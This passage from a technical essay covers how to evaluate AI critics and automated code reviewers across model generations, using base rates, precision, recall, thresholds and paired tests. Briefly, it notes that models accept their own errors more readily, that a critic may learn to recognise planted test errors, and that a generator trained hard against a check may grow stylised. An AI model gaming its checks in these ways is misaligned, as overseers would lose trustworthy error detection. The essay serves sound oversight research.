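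The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. A person can dismiss a wrong flag in a minute or two, but a conference that automatically rejected flagged papers would punish honest authors. Kim and colleagues call every flag an accusation against a named author and recommend human review of each one.

One of their experiments shows a threshold moving over identical evidence. They searched three databases for every entry, then applied three rules to the same results:

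| Flag the entry if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision with 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 84% | 73% | 2% |
| most databases lack it | 42% | 20% | 4% |
| all three lack it | 25% | 5% | 9% |

Real papers are often missing from one database, so the loosest rule flags most genuine references. The strictest rule misses entries that pair a real title with the wrong authors or venue. To catch these, Kim and colleagues built a tool that also looks for contradictions between an entry and the record it matches. It reached 82% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate. Passing its undecided cases to a language model with database access raised recall to 99% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 4%. At a base rate of 2%, only about one in three flags would still be correct. Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

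These projections assume that recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same in ordinary use as in the test, but two of the benchmark's results cast doubt on this. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because the model treats papers newer than its training data as suspicious. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate doubled from 7% to 15% and its recall rose from 75% to 91%, although the model name and prompt stayed the same. With the May figures, its precision at a 2% error rate would have been about 18%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so changes in the tools can alter their ranking even though a change in the base rate alone does not.

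### A precision of 0.955 that turned out to be 0.183

Errors of this size also occur in practice. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, examined a program that scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden moves caused by economic announcements. Official calendars showed which detections were real. The program had run on three sets of candidate dates.

| Candidate dates | Number | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
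|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The detector's measured precision on the third set was 0.183. The base-rate formula predicts 0.177, whereas averaging the results from the first two sets predicts 0.955.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has to hold exactly when recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate all come from the same data. Huang and colleagues measured recall and the base rate on the third set, so only the false-alarm rate of 36%, which they derived mathematically, was independent. More important, the detector was badly broken and nobody had noticed. It compared a two-minute price move with the typical variation over one second, which made ordinary moves look extreme. At Federal Reserve meetings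 there was always a real announcement, so the detector could not raise a false alarm.

Huang and colleagues conclude that tests with a very high share of real events provide almost no evidence about false alarms. But the second set did provide some. The program flagged 11 of the about 36 Fridays that had no announcement, a false-alarm rate of roughly 31%. Even with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, calculating that rate instead of precision would have revealed the problem.

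### CriticGPT's search

A critic that writes free text may have no score to threshold, so developers have found other ways to adjust how cautious or thorough it is. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues did this for CriticGPT with Force Sampling Beam Search, which uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate a critique.

1. The program opens a quotation from the answer, which forces CriticGPT to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four versions.
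2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program opens another quotation at the end of each survivor and samples four continuations of each, making eight longer critiques.
4. It again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has done four rounds. The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, it picks the one with the highest value of reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

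Short critiques from the early rounds remain candidates until the end, so an extra comment is kept only if it lowers the reward score by less than the bonus. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which gave about two, three, four and five comments per answer. They could change the bonus without retraining the critic.

The bonus works like the cost ratio F/M, but it is in units of reward score, which is not a probability. The method includes no rule for adjusting the bonus when the base rate falls from 20% to 0.5%. Adding an empty critique to the candidates would let the critic leave a sound answer unflagged, provided the reward model had learned to score empty critiques properly.

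McAleese and colleagues described an experiment to find the best balance for training, but they considered it too expensive. It would involve collecting human feedback separately at each setting, training a model on each collection, and comparing the models.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

A year and a half later, Trębacz and colleagues described how they had chosen a setting for the code reviewer that OpenAI uses and sells. They want each reported finding to maximise

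P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

This adds a term to the cost rule, because someone has to check every finding whether or not it is right. Write S for the saving from a real bug, V for the cost of checking, F for the extra damage done by a false alarm, and p for the probability that the finding is correct. A finding is worth reporting when

p > (V + F)/(S + F).

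Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a bug saves 300. The reviewer should report a suspected bug if the probability that it is real is above 30/320, or 9.4%. For a typo whose correction saves only 5 minutes, the required probability is above 1, so the reviewer should never mention it. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a misspelt comment in a personal research notebook.

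They put precision first so that people keep using the reviewer. They steer the reviewer with written guidelines, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They call their own balance an "opinionated guess" and let customers change it.

Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs, and dedicated training improved it further.

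In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex model. Authors changed their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Neither figure measures precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem as separate outcomes. Still, the figures suggest that real problems were fairly common. If the reviewer left one comment on each pull request it flagged, about 17% of all the Codex pull requests led to an edit, which is closer to generation A's rate than to generation C's.

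An outside test suggests how cautious the product is. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on 200 pull requests for which experts had confirmed 1,505 comments worth making.

| Reviewer | Comments made | Matching a confirmed comment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 28% | 5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 7% | 29% |
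| OpenCodeReview with GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 32% | 16% |

Claude Code matched 361 more of the confirmed comments than Codex did, but it also made about 15 more unmatched comments for each additional match. Some of those unmatched comments may be correct. The confirmed comments cover every kind of issue, so a reviewer built to report only serious bugs will have low recall.

Li and colleagues built OpenCodeReview, which did better than Codex on both measures with the same model. They attribute its precision largely to a second pass that checks comments against only the changed lines and deletes a comment only if those lines contradict it. This pass can't add comments. The systems differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this filter.

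### Should the critic used in training be more sensitive?

Trębacz and colleagues argue against using one critic for both training and human review. A critic used in training can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer intended, and no one has to read its false alarms.

For generation C, the case for an over-sensitive check in training needs a qualification. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 93% of the outputs that the check penalises are sound. If the false alarms are random, training can average them out, because a sound output still passes 95% of the time and a faulty one only 20%. But if they always hit the same harmless habit, such as an unusual but correct way of writing a loop, the generator learns to avoid it. As real errors become rarer, a larger share of what the generator learns from the check comes from these repeated false alarms.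 Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard against a check may become overly cautious or stylised.

### Precision first and the rare disaster

The case for precision in human review is weakest when a few errors are catastrophic. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) gives an example from one of the outages of November 2026. In July, Microsoft released a fix that could make the servers in front of Microsoft 365 lock up under a particular kind of load. The bug was in production for more than three months before it did any damage. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a reviewer that had passed the change would have looked successful all that time.

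Most of Trębacz and colleagues' deployment evidence can't reveal such a miss. Edit rates and the share of positive reactions to comments (over 80%) cover only what the reviewer reported. They also saw fewer merged changes needing a later bug fix, which is relevant to misses, but they give no figure. A disaster that happens once a year would hardly affect this measure anyway.

Suppose 5 of generation C's 50 errors are severe, and missing one does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, while missing one of the other 45 does as much harm as 5. Suppose also that severe errors are no easier to find than the rest. The strictest setting in the earlier table catches 9 errors and raises 4 false alarms, so the total harm from its missed errors and false alarms equals that of about 4,250 false alarms. For the setting that catches 42 errors and raises 639 false alarms, the total is about 1,510. The strictest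 setting does nearly three times as much harm, almost entirely because it misses four of the severe errors.

Two things could reverse this result. First, severe errors may be easier to find. Pereira and colleagues found significantly higher recall on high-severity bugs than on medium or low ones in every reviewing setup they tested. That favours a strict setting, since the extra errors it misses would mostly be minor. But the gap in recall would have to be very large. In this example, the strict setting would need to catch about three quarters of the severe errors but only a fifth of the others.

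The other is that people may stop paying attention to flags. If they acted on every correct flag at the strict setting but on fewer than about 37% of correct flags at the loose one, the strict setting would be the better choice after all. Trębacz and colleagues in effect assume that attention falls this steeply, which is plausible when 94% of flags are false, but they don't measure it.

Either way, a clean review provides little reassurance if recall is low. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewing agents, and the strongest detected only about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%. With a recall of one third, generation C's error rate falls only from 0.5% to about 0.33% among the outputs that pass. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of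 safety.

The cost rule allows a different threshold for each kind of error. If missing a security hole is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and missing a slowdown is 5 times as bad, the critic should report a possible security hole at a probability of 0.1% but a possible slowdown only at 17%. OpenAI now separates at least one class of severe error. Its *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes a Security Review that users can request apart from the ordinary Code Review. *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), Four Signals' summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that an automated security review inside the company can block a change without human intervention. Blocking makes an error less likely to slip past an inattentive reader, but it also makes each false alarm worse, which raises the threshold.

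For severe errors, a better way to keep the threshold low is to filter out most false alarms before people review them. The critic can pass its flags to a second stage that tries to confirm each one, for instance by writing an input that makes the program fail. People then review only the confirmed flags and a small sample of the rest. The second stage will reject some real errors, so evaluators have to measure the critic's recall on the flags that people receive.

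## Comparing critics across generations of the generator

A critic's precision can fall from 40% on generation B to 5% on generation C even if the critic hasn't gotten worse. Errors may have become rarer, or the remaining ones may be harder to find. The critic may also have changed, because its developer retrained it or a provider updated the model behind it. An evaluator who can't separate these causes may discard a good critic or keep a bad one.

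### Which measures depend on the error rate

The first three columns below use the critic from the running example, with its recall and false-alarm rate held constant. In the last column, generation C's errors are also subtler, and the critic catches only half of them.

| Measure | A | B | C | C with subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 40% | 7% | 5% |
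| F1 | 80% | 53% | 14% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% |

From A to C, precision and F1 fall sharply while accuracy rises. In the last column, the critic catches almost 40% fewer errors, but accuracy barely changes.

Recall, the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy don't depend on how common errors are, but they do depend on which kinds of errors and correct outputs the generator produces. If a critic finds arithmetic slips more easily than reasoning errors, its recall will fall when a new generator stops making arithmetic slips but still makes reasoning errors, even though the critic is as good as before at finding each kind.

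A less obvious case is "verifier gain", which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) recommends instead of accuracy. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. It predicts how much a system would improve if it kept generating answers until the critic accepted one. For the critic in the running example, the gain is 15 percentage points on A, 3.1 on B and 0.4 on C. The gain cannot exceed the base rate, so it has to shrink as generators improve. Dividing it by the base rate removes most of this effect, giving 75%, 78% and 79%.

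### OpenAI's controls in 2022

Saunders and colleagues faced this problem when they compared models of different sizes that criticised their own summaries. People found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'. The critic always had to offer a criticism, so its share of helpful critiques would have fallen simply because more of the summaries were good.

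Saunders and colleagues scored critiques on all summaries and then on only those in which people had found a flaw. Larger models criticised their own work better in both cases. The researchers also paired critics of every size with generators of every size. Flawed summaries from larger models were harder to criticise, but as models grew, the critics improved faster than their task got harder. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs, which may have biased the results, although the researchers believed the effect was minimal.

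The restriction removes the effect of the base rate, but only for flaws that people find. In a separate experiment in the same study, people working alone found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries, while people who saw model-written critiques found flaws in 78%. Some of the extra flaws were minor. But on summaries written to mislead, people working alone found the intended flaw only 27% of the time.

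This can hide part of a real decline in recall. Suppose people find 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and the critic catches 90% and 40%. If 80% of the old generator's errors are obvious but only 50% of the new generator's are, the critic's true recall falls from 80% to 65%. Measured only on the errors that people found, recall would appear to fall from 86% to 78%, so the restriction would hide over 40% of the decline. The assisted labels would be a poor substitute if the assistance came from the critic under test, because they would favour the errors it catches.

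Saunders and colleagues also used a method that needs no threshold. They generated two answers to the same question, used the critic's verdict to choose between them, and measured how much better the chosen answer was than a random one. Being equally harsh on both answers doesn't change which one the critic picks, so it doesn't need to be calibrated to each generator. Because both answers are to the same question, the critic also can't score well just by recognising hard questions. They used this method to compare a model's written critiques with its plain judgement of whether an answer was flawed. On summaries, choosing by the plain judgement gave better answers than choosing by the critiques, and the difference showed no trend with model size.

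The method still depends on the base rate, because the critic can only help when one answer is better than the other. If errors occur independently, 32% of generation A's pairs contain exactly one faulty answer, compared with 1% of C's. A perfect critic would raise A's accuracy by 16 points and C's by only 0.5. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by scoring only the mixed pairs, but that leaves out questions that the generator gets wrong every time. It also does not measure how many false alarms the critic would raise on single answers.

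### Do better generators make subtler errors?

In the largest comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B's recall fell from 68% when it checked mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to 17% when it checked those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They calculated recall only on problems for which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so the decline can't be explained by strong generators failing on a different set of problems.

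Two features of this example may exaggerate the effect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the stronger model's reasoning may have resembled the verifier's own. The verifiers also accepted correct answers from strong generators more often, which suggests that they may have been more lenient towards all answers from these generators. Similar declines appeared with nearly all verifiers and in all three subject areas, so the shared developer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

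GPT-4o's advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the generators became stronger. Two critics that differ greatly in how well they catch an old generator's errors may therefore be nearly equal at catching a newer, stronger generator's errors.

*Hard2Verify* shows that stronger generators' errors are not always harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at solving the problems, were the easiest to catch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct. False-alarm rates also varied by generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 7% of its own correct steps and 15% of GPT-5's.

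*Hard2Verify* reports that one verifier scored 78.3 on an older benchmark and 37.3 on the new one when asked to find the first error. The score combines the verifier's success rate on faulty solutions with its success rate on correct ones, so rarer errors can't explain the drop. But the new benchmark has harder problems, more open-ended proofs and stronger generators, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

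The clearest evidence that errors themselves can become harder to detect comes from checkers that are unaffected by style. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, repeated an earlier analysis of programs written by 17 models, using a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a more thorough set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, so their recall fell from 98.5% to 69%. Since both models' programs faced the same tests, the errors must have changed.

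### When lower recall is a threshold problem

Iyengar got different results for checkers that give scores. He compared how 19 reward models scored wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

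The reward models gave higher scores to all the stronger model's answers, both right and wrong. The same effect appears with the bell-curve critic if every output from a new generator looks more polished, which lowers all suspicion scores by half a standard deviation. At the old threshold, recall falls from 80% to 63%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1.6%. Balanced accuracy falls from 87.5% to 81%, even though the critic separates faulty from sound outputs as well as before. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation restores the original rates.

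If only the faulty outputs look more polished, recall again falls to 63%, but the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. No threshold can then restore both rates. Evaluators should therefore compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, using a separate threshold for each generator.

A threshold effect could also explain part of Zhou and colleagues' result. In the bell-curve model, a shift large enough to reduce recall from 68% to 17% would also reduce a 20% false-alarm rate to about 1%. This is consistent with their finding that verifiers accepted most correct answers from weak generators and nearly all from strong ones. Their verifiers returned only a verdict of right or wrong, so there was no threshold to adjust.

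Iyengar's finding is weaker evidence about a generator like C. His study compares two models from one family and counts how many reward models changed in each direction, not by how much. It also allows a false-alarm rate of 10%. At the 0.1% rate that generation C may require, only the sound outputs that look most suspicious matter, and their scores could change differently from the rest. But Iyengar shows that a fixed threshold can make errors look harder to detect than they are, and he recommends measuring a verifier again whenever the generator changes.

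### Models are more likely to accept their own errors

Developers often build a new critic from the same model as the new generator. This can lower the critic's recall on that generator's errors, even if it is better than the old critic at finding other models' errors.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, using a fresh conversation for each answer and with the name of the model that wrote it withheld. A model may accept many of its own errors because it is lenient in general or because its errors are convincing to any judge. Even after the researchers adjusted for both, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

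For a critic that catches 80% of comparable errors by other models, those odds ratios would mean a recall of about 63% or 32% on its own errors. The models in the study were fairly small, and the questions depended on fine visual details, so the figures may not apply to a leading model that reviews code. Jin and colleagues found a likely reason for the effect. When models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A critic that shares the generator's mistaken belief will accept the mistake even if it has no preference for its own work.

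Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. A stronger model that checks itself is also checking a stronger generator's errors, so the self-checking result mixes two causes. The comparison with other models in the same family is more informative. Across families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own.

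Whether a model wrote the work it is reviewing doesn't always matter much. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept a correct fix to their own draft, and found little or no such bias. But accepting a fix that a program has verified is easier than finding an error unaided. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests that an error's plausibility matters more. A model shown substitute wrong answers changed 75% of those that were hard to reject, 93% of those that were easy to reject and 99% of those that were unrelated to the question. A model's own errors are usually plausible to it, which would make them hard to catch whether or not it recognises them as its own.

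### Testing every critic on every generator

The way to separate these causes is to run both the old and the new critic on errors from both the old and the new generator. Suppose an evaluator has 200 faulty outputs from generation B and 200 from C, and sets each critic's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on each generator's sound outputs. The critics catch the following shares of the errors:

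| | Generation B's errors | Generation C's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 160 of 200 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| New critic | 172 of 200 (86%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

The new critic is better on both sets, but an evaluator who tested each critic only on the generator of its time would see recall fall from 80% to 68% and might conclude that the new critic was worse. The old critic's recall dropped by 25 points because C's errors are harder to find, and the new critic recovered 13 of those points.

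The same numbers explain what happened to precision, because the odds that a flag is correct are proportional to the odds of an error and to recall:

| | Odds that a flag is correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic on generation B | 0.67 | 40% |
| After errors become rarer | 0.080 | 7.4% |
| After errors also become subtler | 0.055 | 5.2% |
| With the new critic | 0.068 | 6.4% |

Errors became rarer, which divided the odds that a flag was correct by about 8.3. They also became subtler, which divided the odds by a further 1.45, while the better critic multiplied them by 1.24. Almost all of the fall in precision therefore came from the generator making fewer errors, not from the critic.

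The two critics should review the same items, because this makes their difference easier to measure. On generation B's errors, both critics caught 154, only the new one caught 18, only the old one caught 6, and neither caught 22. The comparison depends on the 24 errors where they disagreed. If the critics were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these, and a split as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test. In general, if the new critic alone catches x of n errors and the old one alone catches y, the standard error of the difference in recall is

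√( x + y − (x − y)²/n ) / n.

For generation B, this gives a difference of 6 points ± 4.7. If the evaluator had tested the critics on separate samples of 200 errors, the margin would have been ±7.3 points, too wide to show that the new critic was better. On C's errors, the new critic caught 36 that the old one missed and missed 10 that the old one caught, so the difference is 13 points ± 6.4. The new critic's advantage seems larger on C than on B, but only by 7 points ± 8, so this could be chance.

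Generation C's 50 natural errors are too few on their own for this comparison. If the new critic alone caught 9 of them and the old critic alone caught 3, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the critics were equally good. If the evaluator adds planted errors, the critic that catches more of those should also catch more of the natural ones.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives an example of a paired comparison. Several reviewers examined the same 30 pieces of software-related work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. Each reviewer examined each piece up to three times, and Song averaged these runs before testing because repeated reviews of one piece are not independent evidence. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly in F1, though this doesn't prove they were equally good. F1 is a fair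 measure here because both reviewed the same items.

The reviewers did find partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song could not tell whether the benefit came from using a different model or a more capable one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether Claude overlooks its own errors.

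An evaluator needs both a fixed set of errors and a fresh set from each new generator, because a critic may improve on familiar old errors while it gets worse on new ones. The fixed set shows whether the critic has changed. If a supposedly unchanged critic's score on it shifts by more than the usual variation between runs, the provider may have altered the model. The fresh set measures how well the critic handles current errors. The fixed set has to stay out of the critic's training data for as long as it is in use.

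Each set also needs sound outputs so that the evaluator can compare false alarms and set the thresholds. The old critic must stay available until it has reviewed the new generator's outputs. If its provider withdraws it first, the evaluator can reuse the critic's saved reviews of generation B but can't get its result for C. The evaluator then couldn't tell which of two possible explanations accounts for the fall from 80% to 68%.

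A two-by-two comparison also can't isolate a critic's tendency to accept its own errors. If the new critic is built from generation C and does unexpectedly badly on C's errors, it may be prone to the same errors, or its training may have prepared it better for older ones. Adding critics and generators from other developers lets evaluators use the approach of Jin and colleagues, which has separate terms for each critic's leniency, the difficulty of each generator's errors, and cases where the two are the same model. The extra critics need more computing but little human work, because they can review errors that people have already labelled. Extra generators need more human work, because someone has to find and confirm their errors.

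## Renewing the tests and the critic at each model upgrade

When a developer replaces generation B with generation C, the evaluator has to determine how the critic performs on the new outputs, which old test items are still useful, and whether the critic needs retraining. Suppose there is money for 2,000 expert reviews. In each review, an expert spends 15 minutes reading an output and deciding whether it is faulty.

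### Dividing 2,000 reviews

For generation B, ordinary outputs contained enough errors to test the critic without planting any. Experts read 1,800 outputs without seeing the critic's comments and used the other 200 reviews for second readings. The 1,800 outputs contained about 72 errors, a base rate of 4% ± 0.9 percentage points. The critic's recall was 80% ± 9 points, its false-alarm rate was 5% ± 1 and its precision was 40% ± 8.

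The same plan would find about nine errors in generation C's outputs. If the critic caught seven of them, the interval for its recall would run from 45% to 94%. Nine errors are also too few to show what kinds of mistake C makes.

A better plan for C starts by running the critic on 10,000 ordinary outputs, which takes computing but no expert time. If its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged, it flags about 538 of them. The evaluator then divides the reviews like this:

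| Part | Reviews | What it estimates | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 400 outputs | 400 | Base rate, without relying on the critic | 2 errors, so 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Remaining flagged outputs | 516 | Precision and false-alarm rate | 40 of 538 flags correct: precision 7.4% (5.5% to 10%), false-alarm rate 5.0% ± 0.4 points |
| More unflagged outputs | 622 | Recall on natural errors | 1 miss in 1,000: recall 81% (43% to 96%) |
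| 100 planted errors | 300 | Recall on each type of error | 80% ± 8 points overall |
| Sound items | 0 | Future false-alarm rates | 398 sound outputs from the audit |
| Second and third readings | 162 | Mistakes in the labels | About 20 disputes to settle |

The audit already covers about 22 flagged and 378 unflagged outputs, so 516 and 622 more bring the totals to 538 and 1,000.

The audit gives a poor estimate of the base rate, but it can reveal a rate much higher than expected. If C still made errors as often as B, the 400 outputs would contain about 16 errors. The audit also supplies the sound items, including those in which errors are later planted. Each planted error needs only three more reviews because someone has already confirmed that the original output is sound.

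Experts should check the flags before anyone plants errors, because the confirmed errors show what to plant. Those errors over-represent the types the critic is good at catching. To correct for this, the evaluator divides the number of natural catches of each type by the critic's recall on planted errors of that type:

| Type of error | Natural errors caught | Planted errors caught | Estimated natural errors |
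|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 9 | 19 of 20 | 9.5 |
| Faulty reasoning | 13 | 25 of 30 | 15.6 |
| Overlooked instruction | 18 | 36 of 50 | 25.0 |
| Total | 40 | 80 of 100 | 50 |

This is fault seeding, applied to one type at a time. The estimate of 10 missed errors holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. The sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs provides a rough check. If the critic missed 10 errors among all the unflagged outputs, the chance of finding four or more in the sample is about 2%. If its true recall were 50%, its 40 catches would imply 40 misses, and the chance would be 62%. An evaluator who finds four or more should therefore stop trusting the recall measured on planted errors.

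The checked flags are also enough to choose a new threshold, because a stricter threshold flags a subset of the same outputs. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 9.1% cut-off calculated earlier would keep about 98 of the flags.

### What this budget can't settle

The new plan gives a narrower interval for precision than B's plan would have (5.5% to 10%, instead of 3.5% to 14%), about 41 natural errors to study instead of nine, and a separate estimate of recall for each type. It does not measure recall on natural errors any more precisely. Measuring that to within 10 points would still take about 12,400 reviews.

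The budget is also too small to detect a moderate fall in recall. If recall had dropped from 80% to 65%, the sample of unflagged outputs would still contain at most one missed error about 31% of the time. Recall on severe errors can't be measured either, because the 10,000 outputs may contain only five severe errors.

The most worrying type of error is one that the critic never flags. Suppose five of C's 50 errors are of this type. There is a 57% chance that the sample of unflagged outputs contains none of them, in which case the evaluator would not know to plant any.

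### Which test items to retire, keep and replace

An error that every critic catches no longer helps to compare critics. *Code-A1* (2026) handles this problem automatically. It trains a model that writes programs against a model that writes tests, and keeps a "Mistake Book" for each question, adding new tests that the current programs fail and deleting old ones that they now pass.

Removing errors that every critic catches works for training, but it would distort a measurement of recall. Suppose a critic catches 80 of 100 planted errors, including 40 that every critic catches. Removing those 40 would lower its measured recall from 80% to 67% (40 of 60). The evaluator can stop running most of the easy items, but should still count them as caught when calculating recall. A few should stay in every test in case a later critic starts missing them.

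In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested code reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a human-confirmed bug. Changing to a better model sometimes made the reviewer miss bugs it had previously caught, in up to 8.9% of cases. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was at most 1.2%.

Error types that the new generator no longer makes should get zero weight in the reweighted recall, but the evaluator should be slow to discard them. A type could be missing from a small sample by chance, or it could return in a later model.

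There is good evidence that different models make different errors. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) collected faulty programs from several sources for the same tasks. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tended to make mistakes with data types and software libraries, while the stronger gpt-oss-20b more often mishandled edge cases and constraints. People who edited a model's faulty drafts mostly left errors of logic. A language model assigned these categories, but a separate comparison of the edits also found that bugs from the same source resembled one another.

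The evaluator should replace the old generator's sound outputs at every upgrade, because the new generator's style may make a critic flag sound outputs more or less often. The 398 sound outputs from C's audit are suitable replacements because they are a random sample. The evaluator should not add all 498 rejected flags, because that would greatly overstate the false-alarm rate.

The exception is the fixed set for checking the critic itself, which keeps some of B's errors and sound outputs. Each planted error also needs a record of who or what planted it, when, and which critic screened it. McAleese and colleagues changed their screening critic twice and merged several months of data into one training set. Without such records, nobody could tell whether later bugs were harder or had only been screened by a different critic.

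### Signs that a test has aged

Confirmed catches should fall when a generator improves. Between B and C they drop from 320 to 40 per 10,000 outputs, even though recall stays at 80%. A fall that the base rate doesn't explain is a warning sign, especially if planted recall is rising. Suppose after several rounds of retraining, planted recall has risen from 80% to 95%, but natural catches on C have fallen from 40 to 25. The critic has probably learned to recognise the planted errors. A fall that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the evaluator should repeat the count before replacing the whole set of planted errors.

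The share of comments that lead to a change should fall too, because precision drops from 40% to 7%. The number of comments should also fall, from 800 to 538. If the critic instead makes more comments and people act on fewer of them, its false-alarm rate has probably risen.

Automated code reviewers leave enough public data to track changes in their performance from day to day. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, used a language model to judge whether programmers acted on automated comments in more than 500,000 pull requests. They looked for sudden shifts in each tool's score and found eight across six tools, five of which matched updates the vendors had announced. For five of the shifts, they also had before-and-after results on a fixed set of 50 pull requests, and in all five the results moved in the same direction as the tool's score on live pull requests.

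This suggests a low-effort routine of running a new test with expert labels whenever the live figures change. However, the live figures are a poor measure of how many errors the critic misses. The two methods ranked 11 tools similarly by precision (a correlation of 0.69), but their F1 rankings, which also depend on recall, did not agree.

The study also shows the danger of mixing versions. The tool Qodo ranked tenth on live data but fifth on the fixed set. About two thirds of its live data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower.

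The fixed set's list of known issues had also aged. All 20 tools missed the same six of its 136 issues, while at least three tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that were not on the list. Some of those concerns may be false alarms that the tools share, so experts have to check them before adding them to the set. Until then, reporting a real but unlisted bug lowers a tool's measured precision.

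A critic's score can also rise because it writes more comments. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the share of bugs that the best reviewer found in its top five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, five months later. The average number of comments per review also rose, from about 2.3 to 6.3. The share of bugs found in the first comment alone rose less, from about 36% to 42%. The newer model is clearly better, but much of its lead depends on people reading more comments. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results don't show how many false alarms came with the extra comments.

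Instructions for the critic can also become outdated. A prompt asking for more comprehensive findings raised the share of bugs found by five or six percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but made little difference for Opus 5. The researchers recommend re-evaluating reviewers periodically as models change.

### Retraining the critic on current errors

An unchanged critic can become less useful as the model it reviews changes. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, search for information and carry out tasks in simulated homes and laboratories, with a critic commenting on each attempt. The agents' typical failures changed during training, although some persisted in the household and laboratory tasks. A small agent scored 82.9 on the laboratory tasks when the critic trained alongside it. With a frozen critic it scored 68.6, less than the 79.1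 it scored with no critic.

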